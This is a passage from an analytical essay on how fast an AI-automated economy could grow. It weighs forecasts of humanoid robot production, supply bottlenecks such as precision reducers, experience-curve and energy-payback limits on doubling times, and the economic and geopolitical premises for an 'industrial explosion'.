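| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | 10–16 months |

The last column is based on past emergencies. US fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier rose 2.2-fold. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier rose 1.4-fold. Production of robot arms now grows about 1.09-fold a year, and the same proportional increases would raise that to between 1.5-fold and 2.4-fold. Production of arms alone would then double every 10 to 20 months, a slightly wider range than for all mature types.

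The result depends on the choice of precedents. The multiplier for small attack drones rose only 1.2-fold after the invasion of Ukraine, and a boost of that size would leave robot arms doubling every 32 months. The 10–16 month range includes Binder's figure of 1.2 years for a whole machine economy, but that agreement is not confirmation, since a single industry can grow faster than a whole economy.

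Denain and Rivière then look for the part that would run out first. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful enough for far more robots than are made today. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so production is limited to about 500,000 humanoids a year even if every reducer is used for humanoids. A second type, cycloidal reducers, gives the same limit. Torque sensors would allow 1.25 million humanoids, planetary roller screws 1.5 million and servo motors 4.5 million.

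Making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but not the clean rooms of a chip plant, so suppliers should be able to expand. Denain and Rivière think a fourfold increase by 2030 is a reasonable minimum. With very strong demand, they consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. More dexterous hands would lower the number of humanoids. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

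Building factories delays production. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no constraint and at least two years in most Western countries, though a US car plant can be refitted in six to ten months. If demand surged at the end of 2027, construction would take up much of 2028. They conclude that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 and that 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that people manage and staff the factories throughout.

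### Converting car plants

Todd gets a much larger number by comparing the weight of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If a robot weighs 80 kg and half of the car industry's capacity carries over, converted plants could make about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. He suggests reaching this rate might take less than five years, if robots could truly replace human workers.

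Weight is a poor measure of manufacturing effort because a car contains large pressed panels and castings, while a humanoid has dozens of precise joints in a twentieth of the mass. Floor space gives a much lower estimate. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, and Denain and Rivière estimate that a dedicated robot factory would make 0.09 humanoids per square foot. At that rate, converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A billion robots would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current production, and car plants don't make them.

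The five years look too short as well. According to a reply to Todd in *How quickly could robots scale up* on the forum LessWrong, US production of combat aircraft grew about tenfold in one to two years early in the war and then roughly doubled each year. At that pace, robot production starting at 10,000 a year would reach about a million a year after five years. Todd estimates that without converted car plants, yearly doubling from 10,000 to a billion would take 17 years. He expects advanced AI to make this two to ten times faster, though that is a guess.

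One speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is more cautious and expects 10 to 20 years between a humanoid with all the necessary abilities and the first 100 million or billion cost-effective ones. Even at that pace, the number of robots would double every one to two years, starting from today's total of around 75,000.

### The forecasts against 2026

The figure for the third quarter of 2026 is equivalent to about 64,000 humanoids a year. The table shows how fast that rate would have to grow to match each forecast. The first row instead uses Smart Analytics Global's own figure of 60,000 for 2026.

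| Forecast | Humanoids a year | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, for 2030 | 500,000 | 16 months |
| Denain and Rivière, "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 | 1.5–3 million | 10–12 months |
| Denain and Rivière, with 10–30 times as many reducers | 5–15 million | 7–8 months |
| Todd, five years from now | 1 billion | 4 months |

Production in 2026 doubled in about seven months, fast enough to reach the 5 to 15 million if it continued for another four years. But early growth is easier, because this year's humanoids needed only about a tenth of the world's planetary reducers and the growth came from sales to theme parks and laboratories rather than factories. At the same pace, production would reach the current reducer limit of 500,000 a year around the middle of 2028. By then, suppliers will need to have expanded and factories to have found the robots worth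 buying. The market forecast of 500,000 in 2030 assumes much slower growth.

Car-plant conversion has barely started. Tesla announced in January 2026 that it would stop making two car models and convert its factory in Fremont, California, to making humanoid robots, according to Robozaps. The planned capacity is up to a million robots a year, but Live in the Future expects only low volumes in 2026 in its tally. Nothing so far supports the speed Todd estimated, but this doesn't refute the estimate, which assumes capable robots that don't exist yet.

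Binder counts one robot as four full-time workers, so producing 10 million robots a year would add the labour of 40 million people annually, equal to a quarter of the US workforce. At that rate, robot supply would hardly delay the first doubling of a machine economy. This year's production rate would add the labour of about 250,000 people annually, even if the robots worked as well as he assumes. How much robot supply delays the first doubling therefore depends largely on whether robot makers expand before AI can do factory work or only afterwards.

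### Who builds the robots

Robot arms already help make other robots. The best-known case is the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, which uses its own robots to build more robots. People still design, install and maintain these production lines.

Humanoid factories depend more on people. The US company Agility Robotics has a 70,000-square-foot factory in Oregon called RoboFab. It makes roughly 150 to 500 humanoids a year and has a stated target of 10,000 a year with 500 staff. Denain and Rivière think 6,000 is more realistic. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, a robot would take 100 hours of human work at the stated target and about 170 hours at 6,000 a year. These figures count only the work at Agility's own factory, not the hours that go into motors, gears, chips and steel.

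Scaling this up takes more people than the forecast allows for. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Based on battery and car plants, they assume these factories would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. At RoboFab's planned staffing levels, they would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect larger factories to need fewer people per robot, but even the top of their range assumes about a sevenfold reduction, which is a lot.

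Unitree plans to equip its new manufacturing base with automated assembly lines, inspection instruments and warehouses, according to saranormous's (2026) translation of its filing. This suggests that people still do much of that work in its existing plants. Final assembly also involves threading cables through joints and fitting small connectors, the kind of work robots are still worst at.

If a humanoid could do this work at human speed around the clock, it would take four to seven days to do as much labour as its own assembly required, which is 100 to 170 hours. At a quarter of human speed, it would take two and a half to four weeks. Either would be a small part of the time a machine economy takes to double, so assembly labour matters mainly while robots can't do it at all.

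## Allowing for doubling times that shorten with experience

Every maximum growth rate so far assumes that production methods stay fixed once the economy has chosen them. Binder assumes this in estimating that the economy would double roughly every year, but he expects the assumption to fail within a few doublings, when AI minds would far outnumber human ones. Even without new science, building more machines should make machines cheaper, as the experience curve describes for ordinary products. In a machine economy, cheaper machines would also speed up growth, so experience would accumulate faster.

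### How the formula reaches infinity

Suppose the cost of a machine halves each time the stock of machines doubles *n* times. A machine that costs half as much to make pays for itself in half the time, so the growth rate doubles. If the stock starts at *K*₀ with a growth rate of *g*₀, then

*g* = *g*₀ (*K*/*K*₀)^(1/*n*).

The stock grows by *gK* a year, and solving for *K* gives

*K* = *K*₀ / (1 − *g*₀*t*/*n*)^*n*.

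The denominator reaches zero, and the stock becomes infinite, when *t* = *n*/*g*₀. With *n* = 3 and an initial doubling time of one year (*g*₀ ≈ 0.69 per year), that happens after about 4.3 years.

A value of 3 means that cost falls by 21% with each doubling of cumulative production, close to the first published example. In 1936, Theodore Wright noticed that one type of plane, made in one factory, got about 20% cheaper with each doubling, according to the complexity scientist Doyne Farmer in an interview with Volts.

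| Doublings needed to halve cost, *n* | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Doubling time by then | Stock becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 9 hours | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 3.9 years | 5 weeks | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 5.4 years | 3 months | 7.2 years |
| 10 | 7.2 years | 6 months | 14 years |
| Never | 10 years | 1 year | Never |

With *n* = 3, each doubling takes about four-fifths as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite time. After 30 doublings, the stock is a billion times its original size and the next doubling takes less than eight hours. The infinitely many doublings that remain take a day and a half in total.

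No real economy could do this, because steel takes time to cool and trucks take time to drive from a mine to a smelter. The formula assumes that cost can fall towards zero and that a new machine starts work the moment it is paid for. The figure of 4.3 years is therefore an upper limit on how long the formula can hold, not a forecast.

### Adding floors

A better formula includes a part of the cost that experience can't remove and a minimum time to build. The next table uses *n* = 3 and invented values for both. The fixed part of the cost, for materials and energy, accounts for a tenth of the original payback time. The minimum build time is a lag of one month, with the same correction for delays as before.

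| Size of the stock | No floors | Cost floor | Cost floor and one-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| 8 times | 6 months | 6.6 months | 7.3 months |
| 512 times | 6.5 weeks | 11 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 1 billion times | 9 hours | 5 weeks | 8 weeks |

The floors hardly matter for the first few doublings, so the original formula is a reasonable guide to those, but later the floors determine the doubling time. Lags alone are enough to prevent infinite growth. Even without the cost floor, machines a thousand times cheaper would still double only about once a week if each took a month to build.

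Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and Binder reports that the best iron and aluminum plants already use no more than about twice that minimum. The ratio has barely changed in decades. The energy needed to make a ton of aluminum can therefore halve only about once more, however many tons the economy makes. Experience could still reduce the amount of metal in each machine.

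### How quickly costs might halve

Davidson and Hadshar think the stock of robots will probably double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They found no trustworthy data for robots and used figures from other sectors, mostly from papers by Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020):

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | What has to double |
|---|---|---|
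| Chemicals | 1–10 | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | Production |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Production |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research spending |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research spending |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | Research spending |
| Robots, from the investment firm ARK Invest | 1 | No raw data given |

An upper limit of 5 seems too low, because the ranges for chemicals, energy and agriculture extend to 10 and a machine economy needs a great deal of energy and chemicals. Unitree's accounts also suggest a higher limit. The 7% learning rate for its humanoids corresponds to an *n* of almost 10, although the 15% rate for its robot dogs corresponds to about 4. The figures based on research spending also apply here only if research grows in proportion to the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar find this assumption roughly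 reasonable, because more robots provide more data and can run more experiments.

Growth rates in today's robot industry are not generally rising. Denain and Rivière find that production of drones and wheeled robots is growing slightly slower than exponentially. Demand probably explains much of this, and neither product helps build the factories that make it, so the trend is only weak evidence about a closed loop.

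### How far learning could go before energy runs out

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how short the doubling time could get before growth reaches the Earth's limits. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and each needed 100 watts, as a human body does, there could be 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids made by early 2025. At their learning rates, this growth would shorten a one-year doubling time to a few days in the slow case, a few hours in the middle case and less than a second in the fast one.

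The result depends on starting from a very small number of humanoids. Steel mills, power plants and construction equipment already exist in huge numbers, and they can't grow a billionfold. The same 5% of sunlight is about 550 times the energy the world uses now, so an economy of today's size could double only nine times before reaching that limit. Nine doublings would shorten a one-year doubling time to three and a half months with *n* = 5, or six and a half weeks with *n* = 3. Reaching one week would require an *n* of about 1.6. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital could hold growth back if their production improves more slowly with experience than robot production does, which seems likely for mature products.

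### Do human learning rates apply to machines?

An experience curve measures cost in money, and much of that money pays for labour. A factory that makes the same product with the same machines and half the workers has moved down its curve, but in a machine economy, where labour is already cheap, the change would hardly affect growth. Growth there depends on how much capital and energy each new machine takes. By that measure, US industry has got worse since 1947, as its old recipes showed. A machine economy would have reason to save capital instead of labour, but nobody has measured how fast industry learns when saving capital is the main goal.

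AI could learn faster than people. If it learned ten times as much from each machine, the effect would be the same as having built ten times as many. With *n* = 3, that would be a one-time cut in costs of a little over half, and later improvements would follow the old curve. The gain would be larger if AI could design good machines from theory and skip most of the trial and error, or if it could solve problems where human engineers would get stuck.

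However, some lessons take a fixed amount of time to learn. To find out whether a bearing lasts a year, someone has to run it for a year or trust an accelerated test. By the end of a year-long test, an economy that doubled every month would have thousands of times as many bearings as it had at the start.

### A solar design that pays back in days

Engineering limits are a better guide to the fastest possible growth than extrapolated learning rates. Binder has sketched a power system that is as light as possible and lasts one year instead of the usual 25. The design assumes decades of engineering progress but no molecular manufacturing. The panel is a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick that machines roll out on the ground and staple down. Each square metre weighs 100 grams and delivers 40 watts on average. The film has two light-absorbing layers, each half a micrometre thick,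 made of perovskite, a class of crystals that work well in solar cells.

The full system includes batteries for the night and 1,000 km of transmission lines. Each watt of steady supply takes 0.9 megajoules (MJ) to build, assuming materials take as much energy to make as they do today. A watt delivers 0.086 MJ a day, so the system supplies as much energy as was used to build it in a little over 10 days. More than 60% of the energy used to build it goes into cables, converters and transmission towers, and only 17% into the panels.

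The smelters and factories that make all this also take energy to build. In an economy that grows at a rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so its construction energy has to be spread over a short working life. Binder's estimates for 36 processes give a total payback time of 10.4 + 154*g* days, with *g* measured per day. Since growth can't exceed one divided by the payback time, the limit satisfies

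*g* (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1,

which gives *g* = 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in production and construction lengthen it to 16 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Power system only | 7 days |
| Power system and its light, short-lived factories | 13 days |
| The same, with delays | 16 days |
| Power system and factories like today's, without delays | 32 days |

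The last row suggests that the result doesn't depend entirely on very light factories. Other parts of the design are less certain. Perovskite cells of this kind are not yet in large-scale production, and the battery's catalyst has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. An AI model sized the factories and estimated how long they take to build. World energy use would reach 100 TW after about two and a half doublings, or six weeks at this pace. By then the panels would have exhausted known reserves of iodine and caesium, so the economy would have to extract iodine from seawater and find a replacement for caesium.

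### Why 16 days is not the economy's doubling time

The calculation counts only the energy that goes into the power system and its factories. It leaves out the time and capital needed to make everything else, so it shows how fast an economy could grow if energy were the only limit. In Binder's model, today's other industries would still take five and a half months to double even if energy were free. For the whole economy to double in weeks, engineers would have to redesign nearly every industry as thoroughly as Binder redesigns solar power. He thinks vehicles, robots and chips may be harder to speed up because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

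In a forum comment, djbinder doubts that chips would limit growth with today's technology, because chip plants are a small part of the capital stock. That argument is fair when the economy doubles every year. But in an economy that doubled every 16 days, the average wait of 1.75 years for materials in a new chip plant would multiply their cost by about a trillion. The economy would have to build chip plants in weeks or do without new ones.

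### Bacteria, flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar conclude from the doubling times of living things that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast a robot population could double. Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar consider them too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and at 29°C they grow from egg to adult in seven days. A female can lay 100 eggs a day, so a pair could become about 200 flies in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, double in about six weeks.

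Animals don't necessarily set a limit on how fast machines could replicate, because evolution didn't select for replication speed alone, and engineers might do better. Animals do show that complex, moving bodies can copy themselves quickly, but only with a lot of outside help. A laboratory fly eats sugar and yeast that other organisms made, so it is more like the Autofac, which assembles copies from supplied parts, than like a system that produces everything it needs. A fair comparison would include the plants and microbes that feed the fly.

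Algae come closer to a closed loop, since they grow from sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and minerals. Binder notes that the fastest-growing algae double every couple of hours in good conditions, but algae can't generate electricity, maintain large, stable structures or move energy over long distances.

To rebuild an industrial economy, a replicator would have to make things unlike itself, such as motors, furnaces, power lines and chips. It would need to refine metals and shape parts precisely enough to fit with those from other makers. It would also have to stop copying itself on command and follow new instructions. Davidson and Hadshar observe that nobody can program a fly as they can a computer. They suggest that the machines could receive instructions from AI, or have built-in instincts that switch them from replication to construction. Flies and rats have no such mechanism, and adding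 one would probably make them slower to copy themselves.

### Do smaller machines replicate faster?

In biology, smaller organisms usually do. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 species and nine built or proposed machines, and found that replication time in seconds is roughly

*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ × *M*^(1/4),

where *M* is mass in kilograms. The formula gives about 50 minutes for a bacterium, seven months for a replicator of 1 kg and ten years for one of 100 tons. For machines, they would expect time to rise with the cube root of mass, because a smaller machine's tools have shorter distances to travel, as in the Autofac.

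The machines in the comparison add little support. The formula gives a replication time that is too long by a factor of ten for NASA's lunar factory and too short by a factor of almost four for Freitas's space probe. Both machines are also only proposals, and the NASA team chose its one-year replication time in advance. Freitas and Merkle say that whether the biological law applies to machines still needs to be investigated.

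The geometric argument is sound for cutting, moving and assembling parts, but weaker for processes that depend on heat or chemistry. Some products also have to be large. Tiny machines might build a transmission tower quickly, but the tower would need just as much steel.

### Molecular manufacturing

At its limit, the argument leads to machines that build things molecule by molecule. Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace those workers, and finally machines build at the molecular scale, which Forethought calls "atomically precise manufacturing". AI might also develop this technology earlier, and the economy could then skip much of the growth with large robots.

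Freitas and Merkle imagine such machines copying themselves in about 1,000 seconds. They write that capacity could then grow a millionfold in two and a half days, but a millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, which would take less than six hours at that speed. Their design for a molecular assembler is theoretical, and they estimate that it would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than living things of its size.

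A doubling time of 1,000 seconds looks implausible for a closed loop that runs on sunlight, because making a kilogram of material from natural sources often takes at least a few megajoules, and for many materials a few tens. At 20 MJ, copying a kilogram of machines in 1,000 seconds would take 20 kilowatts. Supplying that would take 500 square metres of even Binder's ultra-light panels, which would weigh 50 kg. The machines would have to copy the panels too, which would take far longer. They could replicate in minutes only if the energy came from outside the loop, as it does when a laboratory feeds sugar to bacteria.

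Binder similarly concludes that molecular machines would still take weeks to double if they stored electricity overnight and sent it across a country, because their batteries and cables would face the same physical limits as in his solar design. He thinks energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days if the machines could do all their work where the sunlight falls.

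## Judging the argument for an industrial explosion

A doubling time shows how fast a machine economy could grow once certain conditions hold. Whether they will hold is a separate question, and the case for an industrial explosion needs five premises:

1. AI becomes able to do people's mental work at a competitive cost. Binder points to AI systems that have begun to produce original proofs of long-standing open problems in mathematics, though his attempts to automate his own job have failed. The test is how much paid work AI does without supervision.
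2. Robots under AI control can do the manual work. Remote manipulators show that machines can do skilled work when people steer them. The test is how fast, how reliably and for how many hours robots work in real factories, where they still do mostly short, repetitive jobs.
3. The machines form a closed loop. Today's industry makes all its own inputs, but with human help. The test is how many hours of human work remain when researchers trace them through every supplier.
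4. Returns are high enough to attract investment. In von Neumann's model the interest rate equals the growth rate, so a loop that can grow at 0.59 per year pays its owners very well. The test is whether machines keep their value as they become plentiful.
5. Nobody stops it. Countries that hold back lose ground to those that don't. The test is whether governments grant permits and export licences when the profits are large.

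Input–output tables are useful for judging whether the loop could grow quickly and earn its investors a return, but they contain no information about how good AI will get or what governments will allow.

### How the main versions differ

Binder makes the narrowest claim, that output could double roughly every year without any new science. Standard growth theory predicts that a rich economy needs new ideas to keep growing, but only because it assumes that nobody can manufacture workers. Binder's claim seems right, but it applies only after engineers have developed the AI and robots, which will take plenty of new technology.

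Davidson and Hadshar first expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it has trained one, but building millions of robots would take years. They then expect industry to go through three stages: AI-directed workers, robots and molecular machines. In the first stage, workers wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI can advise them at every step.

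They estimate that the first stage alone could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |
| Total | About 10 | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded down |

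A tenfold gain looks too high. The factors probably overlap, since top firms owe part of their productivity to good workers. Extra workers also need machines, and a factory that went from 50 hours a week to all 168 would get only 3.4 times as many hours from its equipment. A tenfold increase would therefore also require about three times as much output per machine-hour, but US plants at the 90th percentile produce only 40–50% more than average from the same inputs. An average plant that matched them and went from 50 hours a week to running nonstop would produce about five times as much. Some plants, such as steel mills, already run day and night, so a two- to fourfold gain seems easier to defend. It would happen only once, but it could speed up construction of the first robot factories.

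Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an earlier account in 2023, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He also begins with AI-directed workers. He observes that factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, so an AI that made those decisions would free up a lot of manual labour. These workers would convert the car industry to making robots. He estimates that it could make a billion human-sized robots a year. That figure is probably far too high, because he compares cars and robots by weight, as Todd does.

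Shulman then distinguishes a machine's financial return from its physical return. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of factory work a year earns back its price in months, but only because human labour is expensive. Physical growth depends on how long robots, factories and their suppliers together take to duplicate themselves. Like Davidson and Hadshar, Shulman reckons that doubling everything in a year would raise factory costs about tenfold, but he expects mass production, better technology and savings on labour to offset this increase. He estimates a doubling time of less than a year, later falling to months.

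The offsetting savings are a guess, and they rely partly on AI improving designs quickly. The Stanford economist Phil Trammell said in an interview with Epoch AI that this kind of progress has a limit, because engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many of them a firm assigns to it. Binder's estimate doesn't have this weakness because it uses existing production methods.

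### Slow adoption and robots that stay worse than people

Many economists expect AI to change the economy gradually. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, and objects that it essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model allows for better machines but still gives slow growth for decades if essential tasks remain hard to automate.

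Experience in business also suggests gradual change. The Irish Times' *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* (2026) reports that Walmart's revenue grew by more than $150 billion in five years while its headcount fell slightly. Automation may have helped Walmart grow without adding staff, but the company still employs more than 2 million people.

The record of robotics is an even better reason for doubt. According to an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Silicon Valley leaders have often promised that self-driving cars and humanoid robots would arrive soon, and forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work people can do, are more of the same. Missed deadlines are a good reason to distrust the next one, though they don't show that the technology will never arrive. The factory results from 2026 are stronger evidence, because a robot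 that works at a quarter of human speed and regularly needs help is a poor substitute for a worker, even if it is cheap.

Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to the forecast. He also expects firms to adopt AI workers more the way they hire skilled employees than the way they adopted cars or trains, and notes that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. In a conversation between Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, one of them calls the spread of AI so far "extraordinarily fast". This evidence is weaker for factories than for offices, because a new chatbot user needs only an account, while a firm that automates a foundry has to buy equipment, rearrange the building and keep production going meanwhile.

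Trammell gives a reason why the effects of automation, though modest today, might not stay modest. Pamela Mishkin, a researcher at OpenAI, had to write him an email about a technical question and then discuss it with him on a call. An AI system could have written the email, but she would then have had to learn its choice of terms before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Automating the email alone would have saved her no time, even though automating both tasks would have saved all of it. If many jobs are like this, the effects of automation will come later than a count of automatable tasks suggests, and then more suddenly. Similarly, a robot that can load a machine but can't clear a jam may save little labor until it can do both.

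In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, Shulman answers a related objection, that growth should already be rising if an explosion is coming. He says computers have so far done only a small share of the economy's tasks. Historically, a doubling of computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or roughly 15%. He expects that fraction to rise to one or more as AI takes over more kinds of work. Forecasters can measure this fraction long before any factory runs by itself.

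Binder argues that robot hardware needn't match the human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Engineers can also redesign the job, for instance by mounting a tool directly on a robot arm. He adds that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because remote jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

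That last argument is almost true by definition, since steering a robot from a distance is a remote job. But it requires much more capable AI. AI might replace most office staff years before it could guide a robot through wiring a house. Cognitive labor would then be cheap while physical labor stayed scarce, as in Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, and the number of people would still limit the economy's growth.

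### Would anyone want so many goods?

People may not want twice as many goods every year. A household has little use for a fourth washing machine, and people in rich countries spend much of their money on services. Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This is a strong reply for the first three or four doublings, but it leaves open who would want output to grow a thousandfold.

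Later demand would have to come from new products or from buyers with almost unlimited wants. Two countries in an arms race may never feel they have enough weapons, and AI companies might keep buying power stations and chips. Trammell points out that people tire of more of the same goods, but that new kinds of goods can renew their appetite. New goods usually need new technology, so although production could keep doubling without new science, demand might not keep up. If wages fell, most people might also be unable to buy much of the output. Owners and governments could still buy it, so growth could continue without making most people better off.

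Weak demand would discourage investment through prices. Suppose an investor's machines multiply by 1.6 in a year, but the price of a machine, measured in land, falls by 40%. At the end of the year the machines can buy

1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96

times as much land as before. An investor who ultimately wants land has lost 4%, although the machines are copying themselves as fast as ever. A government that wants machines for a war has gained 60%. The high interest rate in von Neumann's model is therefore a return in machines. It is an equally high return in land or human services only if the relative prices stay the same.

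### Why physical output and GDP could diverge

Falling prices also affect how fast the economy appears to grow. Suppose an economy makes 100 machines a year at $1,000 each, and its teachers give 9,000 piano lessons at $100 each. GDP is $1 million, and machines account for a tenth of it. Each year for ten years, machine output doubles and the price of a machine halves, while the number and price of lessons stay the same.

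| Measure | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|
| Number of machines made per year | 1,024-fold |
| GDP valued at first-year prices | 103-fold |
| GDP with chained prices | 2.1-fold |
| GDP valued at final-year prices | 1.1-fold |
| GDP at current prices | None |

Spending on machines stays at $100,000 a year because the price falls as fast as output rises. Statisticians usually calculate each year's GDP growth using both that year's prices and the previous year's, then chain the years by multiplying their growth factors together. With machines at a tenth of spending, chained GDP grows by only 7.6% a year.

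If each doubling instead lowered the price of a machine by only 30%, machines would make up about three-quarters of spending after ten years, and GDP growth would speed up as their share rose. So a forecast that physical output will double every year doesn't by itself contradict an economist's forecast of much slower GDP growth. To compare them, we would need to know how far prices fall and what people buy.

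Trammell's deeper objection is that "real GDP is not a quantity". He imagines an economy that produces only horses. An index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles can rise without limit, but no number of horses would give people as good a life as a middle-class American has today. Physical output is better for predicting energy use or weapons production, but neither it nor real GDP shows how much better off people would be.

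### Would governments refuse?

Voters might reject mines, power lines and factories on this scale, especially if the same machines took their jobs. Binder replies that construction would then move to more willing US states or countries. He adds that even a joint ban by the United States and China would work only if they also kept robots and advanced AI out of every other country.

The summary of Forethought's interview with Binder describes doubling roughly every year as possible even under heavy regulation. The US tables reflect the cost of rules that firms followed in 2017, such as safety standards, but not the effect of laws that might ban robot factories or limit how many a region can have.

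Shulman argues that restrictions on building in rich countries won't prevent rapid construction, because places like China and Dubai already build cities quickly and governments permit more when the payoff is higher. But he also mentions New York and San Francisco, where legal limits on building have pushed housing prices to several times the cost of construction. Those limits have lasted for years despite the large profits available from building. National governments might behave differently if they feared a rival, so this part of the argument depends more on rivalry than on profit.

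### Possible or likely?

Someone who shared Forethought's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses "show an industrial explosion is possible, but say very little about its likelihood". This is mostly fair, because Binder calculates what would happen after full automation, and his tables can't be used to estimate how likely full automation is.

The gap matters because all five premises have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33%. At 90% each, it would be 59%. These numbers are only illustrations, and multiplying probabilities can mislead in either direction. An AI that could do all mental work would probably also help solve robotics, so anyone who treats the premises as independent will underestimate the combined probability. But people often overestimate the probability of each step in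 a story they find convincing.

Still, the calculation should raise our estimate of the likelihood somewhat. If Binder had found that a fully automated economy took 20 years to double, an industrial explosion with known technology would have been nearly impossible. His result removes that objection. *Explosive growth from AI automation* leaves open the effects of regulation and physical bottlenecks, the economic value of superhuman abilities, and the speed of automation. Binder's work is most relevant to the bottlenecks. His estimates should make an industrial explosion seem much more likely to readers who already expected full automation, but readers who doubt that robots will ever do most manual work have little reason to change their forecasts.

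### What would follow for power between and within states

Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output. In general, a lead of *L* years with a doubling time of *T* years gives an output ratio of 2^(*L*/*T*) if both countries started at the same size and follow the same path.

| Doubling time | Output compared with a rival two years behind |
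|---|---|
| 6 months | 16 times |
| 1 year | 4 times |
| 2.2 years, with Ramsey savings | 1.9 times |
| 4 years, Binder's first doubling | 1.4 times |

The advantage would therefore be modest during the first few years, when the rival has the best chance to respond. It would shrink later if the leader ran out of land or energy first.

The claim that higher output would lead to military dominance needs further premises. Binder argues that an automated economy could outproduce its rivals in every weapon from artillery shells to drones, and would need few soldiers. But a rival with nuclear weapons might deter a country with four times its output. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead, presumably because a rich economy takes about that long to double today. That comparison doesn't work if the economy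 grows by copying existing factories, because a country with twice as many identical factories would have more weapons but wouldn't have more advanced ones unless it also used its extra output for research.

They also discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Such states may find it easier to clear land and hold down consumption, both of which strongly affect the growth rate. But a government that ignores local objections can also ignore warnings about bad investments, as Soviet planners did.

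Binder expects governments to depend less on their citizens. Rulers have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which gave people some power over them. An interview with Davidson, *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), similarly connects the success of democracies after the Industrial Revolution to their need for educated, informed citizens. Binder fears that full automation could turn every state into a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil revenue and can ignore the public.

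This danger comes from automation itself, since even a fully automated economy that doubled only every 20 years would need no workers. Faster growth would mainly leave less time to adapt. The outcome would also depend on who owned the machines and whether elections and courts kept their authority. Norway, for example, became rich from oil and remained a democracy.

A country does lose more by pausing when the doubling time is short. If it pauses for a year while an equal-sized rival doubles, it ends up half the rival's size, whereas at 3% growth it would end up only about 3% behind. But restraint would be impossible only if the countries also saw each other's growth as a threat and couldn't enforce an agreement. Enforcement might be easier than for AI software, because mines, smelters and power stations are hard to hide. An agreement would also be easier to reach before either side had much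 of a lead to give up.
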